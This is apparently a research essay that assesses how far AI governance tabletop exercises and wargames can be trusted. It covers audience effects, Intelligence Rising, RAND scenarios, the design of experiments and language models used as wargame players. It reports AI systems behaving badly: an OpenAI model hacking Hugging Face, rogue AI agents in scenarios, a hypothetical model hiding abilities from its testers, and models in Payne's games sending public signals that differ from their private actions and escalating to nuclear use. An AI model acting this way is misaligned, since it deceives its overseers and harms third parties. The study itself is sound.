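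Experience of office does not seem to protect people from common errors either. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as likely as other people to be swayed by how a choice was worded. They were more likely to stay with a policy described as the status quo, and to keep investing in a project because of what had already been spent on it.

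Other results suggest that role-players' choices can differ from those of real decision-makers. Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006), in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World in Political Science, Military Affairs, and International Relations?*, gave students and military officers the same counterterrorism problem. The groups differed in both their choices and how they made them, and the researchers concluded that students are often poor stand-ins. In nuclear games, too, experienced officials have usually been more cautious than students and online volunteers, though those games also differed in format.

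Part of this disagreement disappears once we separate comparisons from percentages, as with Schneider and colleagues' crisis game. Kertzer's evidence is about comparisons. If a more threatening rival makes students 10 points more willing to use force, it will probably move officials in the same direction, but we can infer little from that about how many officials would use force in the first place.

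The paired experiments also provide little evidence about performance, because participants mostly answer questions on their own and the researchers report totals instead of names. The experiments show that a legislator's private reasoning resembles other people's. But a legislator in front of colleagues has a reputation that a student lacks, so the two could reason alike in private and behave quite differently in company. If so, students may be better than officials at showing what a role requires, because they have less to protect, but they cannot show what an official would feel obliged to say.

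Experienced people may also distrust what they do in a game. Before New Zealand split up a state electricity company in 1999, executives at a competitor, Contact Energy, played the managers of the companies that would be in the new market. They ignored how they had behaved in the game because it was so unlike what they believed firms would do. A Contact manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". This is one man's recollection of a single success, and companies have less reason to tell researchers about games that misled them.

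### Decisions with no precedent

Armstrong recommends role-play especially for situations that involve large changes, because experts have no experience of them. The conflicts he and Green tested do not really support this. A pay dispute or a takeover may have been new to the parties, but students know what an employer, a strike and an offer are, and can guess how people behave when they feel cheated. A player who has to decide what a government does about an AI system more capable than its makers has no such background, so the exercise depends more on the briefing, on forecasts and fiction the player has read, and on the control team's idea of what happens next.

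*Theories and Forecasting in International Relations* (Hermann, Phillips and Thorson, 1973) argues that we can judge whether a forecaster will be right again only if we know how they made their earlier prediction. Somebody who correctly predicted this week's football match, for example, may or may not be right next week. The paper holds that forecasts should come from an explicit theory, partly so that researchers can establish the limits beyond which accuracy may drop sharply. Role-play predictions come from the players' unstated assumptions about people instead, so 62 per cent accuracy on eight familiar disputes does not show where the method stops working.

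How much this matters depends on the purpose of the exercise. Thorson (1974), in *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project*, quotes Charles Hermann's warning that a model which is relatively valid for one objective may be "strikingly unsatisfactory" for another. Players need to choose as leaders would if a planner wants to know whether a government would shut down a profitable AI service, but not if the exercise is meant to find options nobody had considered.

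Predicting a choice is also different from predicting its consequences. Armstrong cites as a success for role-playing a game in which American officers tested the bombing of North Vietnam and found that a limited campaign would fail, as it later did. But President Johnson and his advisers chose limited bombing anyway, and in games like the Sigma series the control team judged what bombing would achieve. The game may have predicted the outcome correctly because its organisers were well informed, whatever the players did.

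Organisers can still check the parts of an unprecedented decision that do have precedents. An AI company ordered to withdraw a model is in some ways like Upjohn facing the drug regulator, and a cabinet arguing over whether to act on an uncertain warning is like many past cabinets. If players handle those cases as the real people did, their choices in the new case deserve a little more trust. How far a likeness holds is a matter of judgement, though, and Green's thesis found that forecasts based on systematic comparison with similar past cases were right only 45 per cent of the time, even for ordinary conflicts. Sometimes real events come to resemble a scenario, as they have begun to do in 2026 with some AI exercises. Organisers can then compare the players' choices with the real ones, provided they recorded what each player chose and not just how the story ended.

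## What have AI governance exercises found, and who was watching?

Published accounts of AI governance exercises rarely show what each player chose. Organisers mostly summarise the discussion and how the scenario ended, so readers judging how far to trust a result have to start with who was present.

RAND, which ran some of the Cold War games, has also run hundreds of simulations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. AGI is usually understood as AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a simulated crisis in which AI agents that nobody controls attack the United States. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises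 about a pandemic that starts with an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) explains how RAND's European branch took a similar format to three governments. Breaking Defense covered a US Army exercise with technology executives. The table lists these alongside *Intelligence Rising*, the exercise based on *AI 2027*, and the company rehearsals that Curi reported.

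| Exercise | Players and roles | Organiser | Record | Real audience | Stated finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Intelligence Rising*, 43 games | Usually 8–12 people, mostly with some knowledge of AI, as the US, China and two technology companies | The game's designers | Forms for 17 games and facilitators' memories, in the paper by Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Teammates, rival teams, facilitator | Deception was common, and nobody delayed the most advanced AI for safety |
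| *AI 2027* exercise | About a dozen people in the session Adler joined, in roles that included the president, safety researchers and the AI itself | The team behind the forecast | Players' own accounts, such as Adler's | Everyone at the table, then online readers | Individual players' lessons |
| Robot Insurgency, four runs | 10–16 people per run, as the president's senior security advisers | RAND | Note-takers' records, in the report by Smith and colleagues | Fellow players, facilitator, note-takers | The response depends on who attacked, and the US needs a plan beforehand |
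| Viral Uplift, ten runs | 119 officials, analysts and other experts, recommending a US response | RAND | Report by Shenk and colleagues | Fellow players and RAND staff | Early warning of outbreaks is the most urgent need |
| European sessions, three | 15–20 senior officials per session, as cabinet members | RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila | Report by Shamir and colleagues | Other officials and the organisers | Governments need agreed thresholds and their own means of testing AI |
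| US Army AI Table Top Exercise 2.0 | Executives from 14 technology companies, with US Cyber Command | US Army | Press briefing, in the article by Breaking Defense | The Army and other companies, then reporters | The right degree of human involvement may vary with the threat |
| "Day after" rehearsals | Teams at OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and other companies | The companies | Private, apart from the article by Curi | Colleagues and superiors | None made public |

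### Hosts, customers and colleagues

In RAND's Robot Insurgency runs, the facilitator played the president's national security adviser, who convenes the meeting, so the person drawing out the players' opinions was also a senior figure in the story. The players needed no preparation and spent two hours on two rounds, discussing options that their imaginary staff presented. RAND asked them for "light roleplay", which meant representing the interests of an office without imitating anyone who had held it. This leaves less room for caricature, but the discussion then shows what well-informed people think a defence secretary ought to want, rather than what any particular one would do.

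The hosts of an exercise can also be its audience. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). According to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, the players came from government, academia and business. The officials among them were discussing national security at an event that an office at the centre of their own government had helped organise.

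The host of the Army's exercise was also a potential customer of the companies taking part. The scenario was a 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an enemy's AI launched repeated attacks on Army networks, arguably adapting faster than human defenders could. Two days after the exercise, Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, asked in front of reporters whether the degree of human involvement should vary, since the appetite for risk might be different in wartime. The question is sensible, but the exercise was a poor place to find out how far to trust automated defences, because executives whose companies may want to sell them to the Army have a commercial reason to sound confident, whatever they think in private.

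### How *Intelligence Rising* works

The fullest record of an AI governance exercise comes from *Intelligence Rising*. Players form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. A turn covers about two years. Each team chooses any two policy actions and divides its AI research effort without knowing the other teams' choices for that turn. The facilitator then announces the results, sometimes after rolling dice, and adjusts the teams' budgets and their scores for soft, hard and cyber power.

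The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, the dice determine whether it is safe.

The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in all. Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher facilitated them, sometimes together. All three had helped to design the game, and they wrote the paper with Alexander Saeri. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that designers who also facilitate end up "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions".

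The facilitators had a form to complete after each game, with a short account of events and ratings of eleven themes, such as espionage and international agreements. They completed it for 17 games. Saeri later gave each facilitator the forms from their own games as a reminder, asked them to list recurring patterns independently, and led a session in which they grouped the answers. This makes it less likely that one person's favourite story dominates. But for the other 26 games the paper depends largely on the facilitators' memories, helped in some cases by a report they had written for a client. They mostly say that something happened in "most games" or "quite a few games" without giving a number.

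The players were mostly people with an interest in AI. In at least 10 games, more than half worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the players' expertise made the games more realistic. But opinions in the field that most of these players worked in or hoped to join could differ sharply from those of a president's voters or a company's shareholders.

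The designers built some of the apparent findings into the game. They made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, so that players would conclude that progress might be faster than they had thought. They also wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead and create problems for governments unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that companies outpaced governments in most games. Real progress later turned out to be closer to the game's pace than the designers had expected, which supports their model of the technology but is not evidence about how leaders make decisions.

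### Secret moves

In most games, teams used underhand tactics in private while posing as honest in public and accusing others of bad behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, Microsoft signs a treaty that forbids it from advancing AI until the safety research is complete, then continues in secret. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would keep its word, and usually at least one broke it.

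"Secret" here means hidden from rival teams. Most teams had two or three members, who could see their own side's moves, and the facilitator had to know about a secret move to decide its result. Nobody could cheat as privately as the students in Hoffman's envelope experiment, so these games cannot show what a player would do if no one could find out.

The contrast between public and secret moves is still interesting because the same teams made both. It resembles laboratory results in which people behaved more selfishly when others could not trace their choices to them. But teams have practical reasons to hide research even if they aren't ashamed of it. Rivals can steal research they know about, and in quite a few games the team in second place attacked the one that seemed about to win.

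The rules also encouraged deception. Each team had its own victory conditions and could make moves in secret, and people who play strategy games generally accept that others may lie to them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that such behaviour is to be expected in a zero-sum game. The facilitator's private question about keeping a treaty may also have acted as a hint, since it reminded players at a dramatic moment that they could betray it.

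Caricature probably explains why American company teams deceived their government much more often than Chinese company teams deceived theirs. The Chinese government and company teams often spent most of the game at the same table, though nobody had told them to. Most players came from Europe or the United States, and many were much less comfortable in Chinese roles, so they may have fallen back on the stereotype of a Chinese firm that obeys the state. The facilitators also noticed that even American players found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

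Performance could have added to the deception if teammates admired cunning moves, but the record offers no way to distinguish this from ordinary play. The rules look like the larger cause of the deception. The practical conclusion about treaties still holds fairly well, because if each side gains by cheating and nobody can check, some will cheat, whoever the players are. The games are much weaker evidence of how often real governments or companies would break such a treaty.

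### Nobody waits

No team in the 43 games delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, though in almost all games the facilitator had explicitly offered the deploying team the option to delay. Many players knew about the risks, and some had spent the game talking about safety while playing an AI company.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. Suppose that teams faced the choice in 40 games and that each had a 10 per cent probability of waiting. The probability that none would wait is

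0.9^40 ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5 per cent. If only 20 games got that far, it would be 12 per cent. The calculation treats the games as independent, which is generous, because three facilitators ran them all and regularly exchanged lessons. On the other hand, the facilitators' memories are probably more reliable here than for what happened in "most games", since a team that refused to deploy would have stood out.

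A wish to look responsible can't explain this result. Many of the people in the room cared about AI risk and would presumably have respected a team that waited, so if players had mainly been trying to please them, at least a few teams should have waited. But players could have raced to look like realists who understood how competing companies behave. They may also have sensed that the designers wanted to warn them about racing, and a race that ends in disaster makes that warning more vivid.

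The rules offer a simpler explanation. More than one team often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. Each team then rolled separately for safety, and the story ended badly if any system was unsafe. Suppose two teams are ready to deploy and each system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe (the numbers are invented). If both deploy, the chance of a good ending is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. If one team holds back, the chance rises to 70 per cent, but the other team gets the technology and very likely wins, because there is no next turn for the first team to catch up. A real company that waits three months can still release its product afterwards, so waiting can do far more harm to a team in the game than it usually does to a company.

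Players also portrayed AI companies as more irresponsible than either government, especially near the end. That might be a caricature or a fair judgement, and many players knew the industry well enough to have good reasons for portraying it that way.

In some games, players paused AI development earlier, before reaching AGI, and this often prevented a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call such caution "perhaps less realistic" but express no similar doubt about the teams that refused to wait at the end. Both judgments may be right, but then the researchers are using their own knowledge of the industry to decide which results to believe, and the games add little to that knowledge.

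Variants of the *AI 2027* exercise show how much depends on the briefing. In one, called Plan A, the American government is far more worried about AI, and more competent, than participants expect it to be in reality, and it leads an international agreement to pause. In another, China has those qualities instead. In one session of each, humans won easily under Plan A, and the AIs won easily in the China version because China had much less leverage over the others. These games can help explore what a pause might achieve, but not whether a president would order one, because the role description already specifies that.

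The no-delay result is therefore best taken as evidence only that even people who worry about safety go ahead when a rival is about to deploy and there is no later chance. Such race pressure may well arise in reality, but we can't infer from the result what a company would do when it has time to wait.

### The safety champion

In almost every game, at least one team took on the role of defending AI safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest this could reflect players' personal biases or a cynical attempt to gain soft power.

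The claim is weaker than it sounds, because a game needs only one champion among four teams. If each team had a 45 per cent chance of taking up the cause, independently of the others, the chance of at least one champion would be

1 − 0.55^4 ≈ 0.91

So the cause could turn up in nine games out of ten even if most teams ignored it.

Soft power is one of the scores that help a government win, so a speech about safety could be an ordinary move in the game. It could equally be sincere in groups where many people had chosen careers in AI governance. A speech performed to earn the respect of colleagues who share the concern would look much the same. Players who became champions of safety midway through a game are especially hard to interpret. They may have recognised a danger they had missed, or worked out what the facilitator hoped they would recognise. The designers say openly that they want to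 raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not compare groups, so it is unclear whether champions were as common among the insurance company staff who played two of the games as among the effective altruists. They do show that players could argue for safety without giving up anything they needed to win. Company teams spent a good deal of time persuading governments that safety mattered, but those racing for the most advanced AI put most of their research effort elsewhere until the end, when they hurried to fill the gaps. Nobody made the large sacrifice of refusing to deploy.

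### Missing plans and missing information

The RAND exercises produced a different kind of result. Most of their findings concern what governments lack rather than what leaders would choose.

In the three European sessions, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had public funding, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download and that had few safeguards, so the government lost its influence over FlowGPT's developer. The officials argued about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for one. They had no assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was to such attacks. They also had no trustworthy way to test the model themselves, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them.

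Performing for an audience hardly affects such findings, because they concern facts that people with access can check outside the exercise, such as whether a ministry has a written threshold for declaring an AI emergency. The audience might even have muted the criticism. Officials have little to gain from admitting in front of colleagues and foreign researchers that their government is unprepared, which makes such admissions more credible.

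Other biases remain. An official who calls for more technical capacity may be asking for a bigger budget, and a main theme of the sessions was how to use the crisis to win money and political will for lasting reforms. The officials also concluded that governments need an independent capacity to test AI models. They were probably right, but the conclusion suits the UK AI Security Institute, which helped organise the sessions and tests AI models itself.

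Performance matters much more for the officials' choices about the developer. Acting against FlowGPT's maker would have meant admitting a failure of oversight and turning on a company the state had promoted as a national champion. The players would not have had to explain that to parliament or to workers who lost their jobs. If they had shut the company down, we could not conclude that their governments would do the same.

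The American exercises also invited players to find gaps. Smith and colleagues wanted to learn what issues the players were trying to resolve, what capabilities they wished they had, and what plans they thought somebody should write. Few people would answer "none" to such questions. In the second round, the players learned that AI agents with no known motive had spread through the world's digital infrastructure, and many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. But the scenario's writers had decided how far the agents had spread, just as the designers of Dark Winter had decided how fast smallpox would spread. The players in Shenk and colleagues' exercises put early warning of outbreaks first after spending the session on an outbreak.

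The designers also fix the premise in advance. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain that each scenario in the series presents both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to a transformative AI future. The exercises can therefore show what a government would lack if that future arrived, but they provide no evidence that it will.

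Similar complaints from players in different exercises are more persuasive than a complaint from any single exercise. In June 2024, federal officials, AI companies and cybersecurity firms held their first joint simulation of an attack on an AI system. Participants said such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Players in RAND's American and European exercises later also asked for response plans.

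One of RAND's results does concern choice. While the source of the cyberattack was still unknown, players in Robot Insurgency favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Because this result is a comparison, it would probably hold even if the presence of others had made everyone somewhat bolder or more cautious. Girven, who worked on the Viral Uplift report, goes too far in presenting the whole series as a "growing body of evidence" on how human reasoning operates. The note-takers recorded the reasons that people gave aloud to their peers, and the Federal Reserve's transcripts suggest that an audience changes the reasons people give quite easily.

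### Rehearsing the day after

The AI companies' own exercises have left almost no public record. Curi reported in October 2026 that executives expected a large-scale event, most likely a cyberattack that would cut people off from banks, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders thought it would come within six to twelve months. Planners assumed that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move fast to shut AI down, but they expected Congress to struggle because the economy depends heavily on AI investment and anyone can already download many capable models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company did not treat its scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

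People who rehearse their own jobs know their roles far better than a student playing a foreign minister does. But their superiors may be watching, and an employee who proposes withdrawing the company's main product takes a risk that an outsider would not. The angry public and the politicians are presumably absent, as Lithuania was from *Ernstfall*, so company staff must imagine how they would react. Their assumption that Democrats would try to shut AI down may be correct, but they brought it to the planning rather than learning it there.

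In *The Day After 2*, Sean Lawson (2026), a writer on cybersecurity policy, calls the exercises a form of useful fiction, a story that companies want a target audience to hear. He says the audience here is Congress. In his view, the story follows a 30-year-old cybersecurity script that treats catastrophe as inevitable and assumes the public will panic. Journalists, he argues, then take the scenario itself as evidence of the threat because such serious people are worried.

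Lawson traces the phrase to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. RAND named a method after the film in the 1990s and used it in a 1996 study of a hypothetical conflict in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks. Lawson notes that in the actual war with Iran, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. RAND's current AGI exercises use a version of the method.

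Curi's report supports part of this argument. The planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress, and executives wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. Lawson's charge doesn't depend on anybody performing during the exercise, because a company could use a sincere discussion for lobbying. But the companies' interest in lobbying has no bearing on whether an attack is likely, and Lawson accepts that contingency planning is valuable.

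### What AI companies did in 2026

In July 2026, an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The event was much smaller than the ones the executives had imagined, but it gave some evidence of how a company behaves afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in Washington that week pushing for a quick rollout of the same model. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI did not notice the hacking, which went on for days, until after the FBI knew about it.

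Altman's visit resembles the behavior of the *Intelligence Rising* teams that would not wait. The delay in noticing supports the European officials' worry about information. It also suggests that their scenario may have been too optimistic, because they feared that a developer would not tell them everything it knew, whereas OpenAI apparently did not know.

Anthropic had behaved differently three months earlier. In April 2026, citing a leap in hacking ability, it gave only selected organisations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could secure their software.

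This doesn't refute the no-delay finding, because the decisions were different. Teams in the game were deciding whether to deploy a technology that would transform society, often on the last turn and with a rival about to do the same. Anthropic was deciding who could use a model that was good at hacking. It could release the model to selected partners and expect to stay in business afterward. A facilitator might well have counted that restricted release as a deployment. Altman's lobbying doesn't confirm the finding either, since a company that wants a quick rollout after one security failure might still hold back a system it thought could permanently escape control.

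Anthropic's restraint also had an audience. NDTV, citing an Axios newsletter, reported that the company had privately warned the government about Mythos before the release. Holding back a model because it is too dangerous makes a company look responsible to regulators and to its own safety-minded staff, and it tells customers that the model is very powerful. This doesn't make the decision insincere, and unlike a player's move, it had a real cost, because a restricted model has fewer customers. But a company that expects credit for caution may be less cautious about decisions outsiders won't hear about.

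Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that Anthropic had temporarily paused some of its AI training by early September. That is a far smaller step than stopping before AGI, but a company slowed part of its own development during a commercial race, which should make us less ready to dismiss the players who paused as unrealistic.

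## How can an exercise be designed so that performance can be measured?

Every team in *Intelligence Rising* played in front of an audience, so the record can't show whether teams championed safety out of conviction or to impress others at the table. To measure how much players perform for an audience, organisers have to vary the audience while keeping the decision the same. Several common precautions weaken the audience's influence, and some also allow this comparison.

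### Shrinking the audience

Most professional military games already have a non-attribution rule, which hides players' identities from outside readers but not from their teammates. The Federal Reserve's transcripts are the best evidence that outside readers affect what people say, but the committee's members had wrongly believed that their meetings were private. A rule protects players only as far as they trust it, so a note-taker who never writes down names offers more protection than an organiser who promises to delete them later. If the organisers publish a list of participants, readers may still guess who said what in a small session. Anonymity also keeps readers from knowing whether a warning about the power grid came from an engineer or a lawyer.

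The organiser can reduce teammates' influence by asking each player to write down an unsigned choice before the discussion starts. In the earlier example of ten officials who all paused an AI model, unsigned ballots would probably have shown six in favour of letting it run. The individual surveys in Schneider and colleagues' game came too late for this, because the players had already heard one another's arguments.

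An early ballot takes a few minutes, but it can harden opinions because people tend to defend a choice they have committed to. The team should still discuss the question and reach a joint decision, since real cabinets don't decide by secret ballot. The difference between the first ballots and the joint decision shows how much the discussion moved people, but it mixes persuasion with deference. A second unsigned ballot at the end helps to separate them. Players who were persuaded will vote for the joint decision, while those who merely gave way will probably return to their first answer.

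Organisers can also hide choices from themselves, as Hoffman and her colleagues did with their envelopes. De Quidt and colleagues report that work by List and others also found that anonymity can change how generous people are, but that Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder found little effect. Hiding choices also creates a problem for a control team, which can't rule on a move it hasn't seen.

Software avoids this problem by passing on a player's move without the player's name. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) explains the design of an online nuclear game and its board-game twin. Online players are relatively anonymous, so existing relationships matter less, as do expectations about how someone from a particular organisation should act. The computer logs every move and message, while a note-taker at the board game can miss important remarks. The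 designers also limited contact between experimenters and players so that the experimenters would not reveal what they expected. However, the online game is less immersive than the board game, which is livelier and more sociable. In the earlier calculations, anonymity reduces the influence of other people in the room but may also reduce λ, the weight that players give to the story.

Keeping superiors out of the exercise removes the people who write players' appraisals. The drawback is that a superior may know more than anyone about the office the players are portraying, and may have paid for the exercise. Superiors could instead form their own team in another room and see only combined results, because a detailed report the next morning would undo the benefit of their absence. The evidence for keeping superiors away is indirect, because the newer Fed members who asked fewer questions after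 1993 were reacting to future readers, and the chairman sat at the table throughout.

### Payment and prediction

Organisers can pay players for matching the real decision in a disguised historical conflict of the kind Green used. Paying for accuracy seems natural because people chose very differently when Holt and Laury's large prizes were imaginary. An invented crisis has no right answer to reward, so organisers can check the players and the format this way, but not the new scenario.

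The size of the payment also matters. Economists usually justify payment with Vernon Smith's induced value theory, which requires, among other things, that the reward outweigh participants' other motives. The economist Olga Shurchkov and others concluded that modest electronic gift cards violate key requirements of the theory. A gift card is even less likely to outweigh a minister's concern for reputation, and many officials could not accept a larger sum.

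Organisers can ask each player how many of the others would order a pause if nobody could find out, then compare the guesses with the unsigned ballots and pay for accuracy. Players may attribute to colleagues a choice they wouldn't admit to making themselves. But their guesses may be wrong. The weapons scientists Gusterson studied, for example, would have predicted one another's moral doubts badly.

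Players' wrong guesses about their colleagues' votes are also useful, because players perform according to what they think the others admire. Suppose six of ten players vote privately to let the model run, but most of them expect only two or three colleagues to do so. The organisers have found a mistaken belief about the group that could push the open decision towards a pause. If the guesses match the ballots, this source of pressure is absent.

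### Saying openly what the organisers hope for

Organisers can also borrow de Quidt and colleagues' method of creating demand effects on purpose. Their mild wording told people that the researchers expected them to choose more, or less, of something than they normally would. It had a small average effect of 0.13 standard deviations, and its largest effect was 0.29, among people deciding how much money to return to somebody who had trusted them. Stronger instructions, which began "You will do us a favor if you", moved choices by 0.6 standard deviations on average, and by more than one in the most responsive task. In a task that required effort, participants valued pleasing the experimenter as much as a 20 per cent rise in pay.

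These effect sizes can be applied to an exercise in which about half of all teams would order a pause. One standard deviation is then 50 percentage points, so the two groups would differ by about 6.5 points with the mild wording and 30 with the strong wording. Detecting a gap of 6.5 points reliably would take more than 900 teams in each group. About 40 per group would be enough for a gap of 30, but the organisers would then know only that the share of teams that would order a pause without the wording is between 35 and 65 per cent.

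Testing the wording on individuals online, using the same scenario, makes more sense and keeps the teams for other questions. The method also assumes that any hidden pressure is weaker than the stated one, and that participants want to help the organisers. De Quidt and colleagues found strong support for the second assumption in their sample, but a general who resents being steered might do the opposite of what the organisers say they expect.

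### Comparing reasons with moves

Panda and Reddie call the debrief after a game analytically essential because it lets players explain the logic of their decisions. It can also expose performance. A player who says that public anger ruled out a treaty, but who never asked the control team about public opinion during the game, may have rejected it for another reason.

But a debrief in front of the same colleagues is another occasion to perform, so players should first write down their reasons privately. Organisers can also have them note a reason with every move, before they know how it turned out. This slows the game, and it can't reveal motives that players don't recognise in themselves. Checking hundreds of pages of notes for mismatches between stated reasons and decisions also takes a long time. Panda and Reddie suggest that language models could search the transcripts for these mismatches,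 with human analysts interpreting them.

### The same scenario with two audiences

Only random assignment would show how far an audience changes the decision itself. Tecott describes how scholars can run "treatment" and "control" games that differ in one respect, so that any systematic difference in the results must come from it. Schneider and colleagues and the SIGNAL researchers varied the players' weapons in this way, and organisers could vary the audience instead.

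Suppose teams of five each play a cabinet that learns a widely used AI model has hidden some of its abilities from its testers. Each team must either order a pause or let the model keep running while testing continues. Players agree beforehand to take part under either of two conditions, and after reading the scenario, each team opens a randomly drawn envelope to learn which one applies.

Half of the teams learn from a letter that the organisers will publish every member's name, first choice and final vote on a given date and send the results to a named group of readers. The other teams learn from their letter that the organisers will publish only totals and will never know who wrote what. Each player then writes down a first choice, the team discusses the problem and decides, and everyone fills in an unsigned ballot, which the organisers do not publish for either group. Facilitators read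 from the same script and don't know which letter a team received.

Several details matter more than they may seem to:

- The organisers must really publish the results, or word will spread and no later group will believe them.
- The readers should be the same for every attributed team. If some teams wrote for AI safety researchers and others for generals, the two audiences might push in opposite directions and the average would show nothing.
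- Consent has to come before the envelope. Otherwise nervous players would leave the attributed group, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

Even if consent is obtained first, the officials who worry most about their reputations may refuse to take part, so the experiment would probably underestimate the audience's effect on them. Like the *Deal or No Deal* experiment, it would also fail to separate stage fright from performance. It would vary only the outside audience, since teammates are present in both groups, though the second ballot would give some idea of the teammates' influence.

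Tecott also warns that behaviour in one invented "road to war" may not carry over to another. Half of the teams in each group could face a second scenario, perhaps one in which the named readers admire boldness. If those teams are performing for the readers, attribution should make the teams bolder.

### How many teams it takes

Suppose that 50 per cent of anonymous teams choose a pause and that attribution raises the share to 75 per cent. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the power of the test) and no more than a 5 per cent chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. These two requirements correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 on the normal curve. The number of teams needed in each group is

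n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.50)² ≈ 55

The first bracket reflects how much certainty the researchers want, the second how much the results vary by chance, and the divisor how large the difference is. A slightly stricter version, which calculates the chance variation as if the two groups were alike, gives 58 teams per group. With five players to a team, the total is 116 teams and 580 people, almost the size of the whole International Crisis Wargame, which took three years.

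Because the difference is squared, smaller effects are much more expensive. The table uses the stricter version.

| Teams choosing a pause, anonymous and attributed | Teams in each group | Players in all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 75% | 58 | 580 |
| 50% and 65% | 170 | 1,700 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 | 3,880 |

The AI exercises fall far short of this. If the organisers of *Intelligence Rising* had randomised attribution across their 43 games, they would have had only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 75 per cent. Each game had four teams, but these don't count as four separate results because teams in the same game react to one another. The three European sessions were too few to detect any effect. Even if two attributed sessions had ended in a pause and the one anonymous session had not, random assignment alone would produce that pattern one time in three.

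However, the main obstacle is the format of the games rather than a shortage of people. At eight to twelve players a game, *Intelligence Rising* drew roughly 350 to 500 participants, not far short of the 580 needed. Organisers chose long games with several sides because they teach players more, but an experiment would have needed many short sessions, each with a single team. Single-team sessions give up the live opponent that Schelling thought essential. This is reasonable for studying how an audience affects one choice, but it would be a poor choice for studying misperception.

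Analysing the players' first choices makes the experiment more sensitive without requiring more participants. Players make these choices before the discussion, so each counts as a separate result, and with 290 people in each group the researchers could detect a shift from 50 to about 62 per cent. However, some audience effects may appear only in the discussion, so the first choices can't replace the team decisions.

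Even if exactly half of the teams in each group chose a pause, the data would still be compatible with a shift of about 18 percentage points in either direction. That result would rule out effects as large as those in the envelope experiment, but not an effect large enough to change a close decision.

### Language models in the players' seats

An experiment with 580 people is expensive, and League and Dawson (2026) argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that even a well-funded programme could not run enough human games to control for everything that varies between players. Language models cost far less to run and have no careers to protect. Researchers have begun to use them as players, and *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper on their use in open-ended wargames, where players aren't limited to a fixed list of moves.

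In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 21 games ran to 329 turns and produced about 780,000 words of reasoning.

The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and made strategic nuclear threats in 76 per cent. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Who won depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one.

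American officials in Pauly's collection used nuclear weapons in two of 26 games. Panda and Reddie object to replacing players with language models because games between models yield data about the models, not about the human behaviour that wargames exist to study. They think models should be expected to escalate because they are trained on published strategy, which focuses on threats and resolve and contains little about tolerating defeat. Payne likewise presents his work as a study of machine psychology, and argues that such simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

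League and Dawson doubt that training is the explanation. In their own game, two nuclear powers with a border dispute found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after Red, one of the two, received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times, and their game also let players write their own moves while Payne's offered a list, so they can't say which difference mattered. Still, the finding resembles what happened with human players in SIGNAL and *Intelligence Rising*, where the scoring seems to have driven much of the players' behavior. More runs with one model wouldn't settle the matter, because each would reproduce that model's bias.

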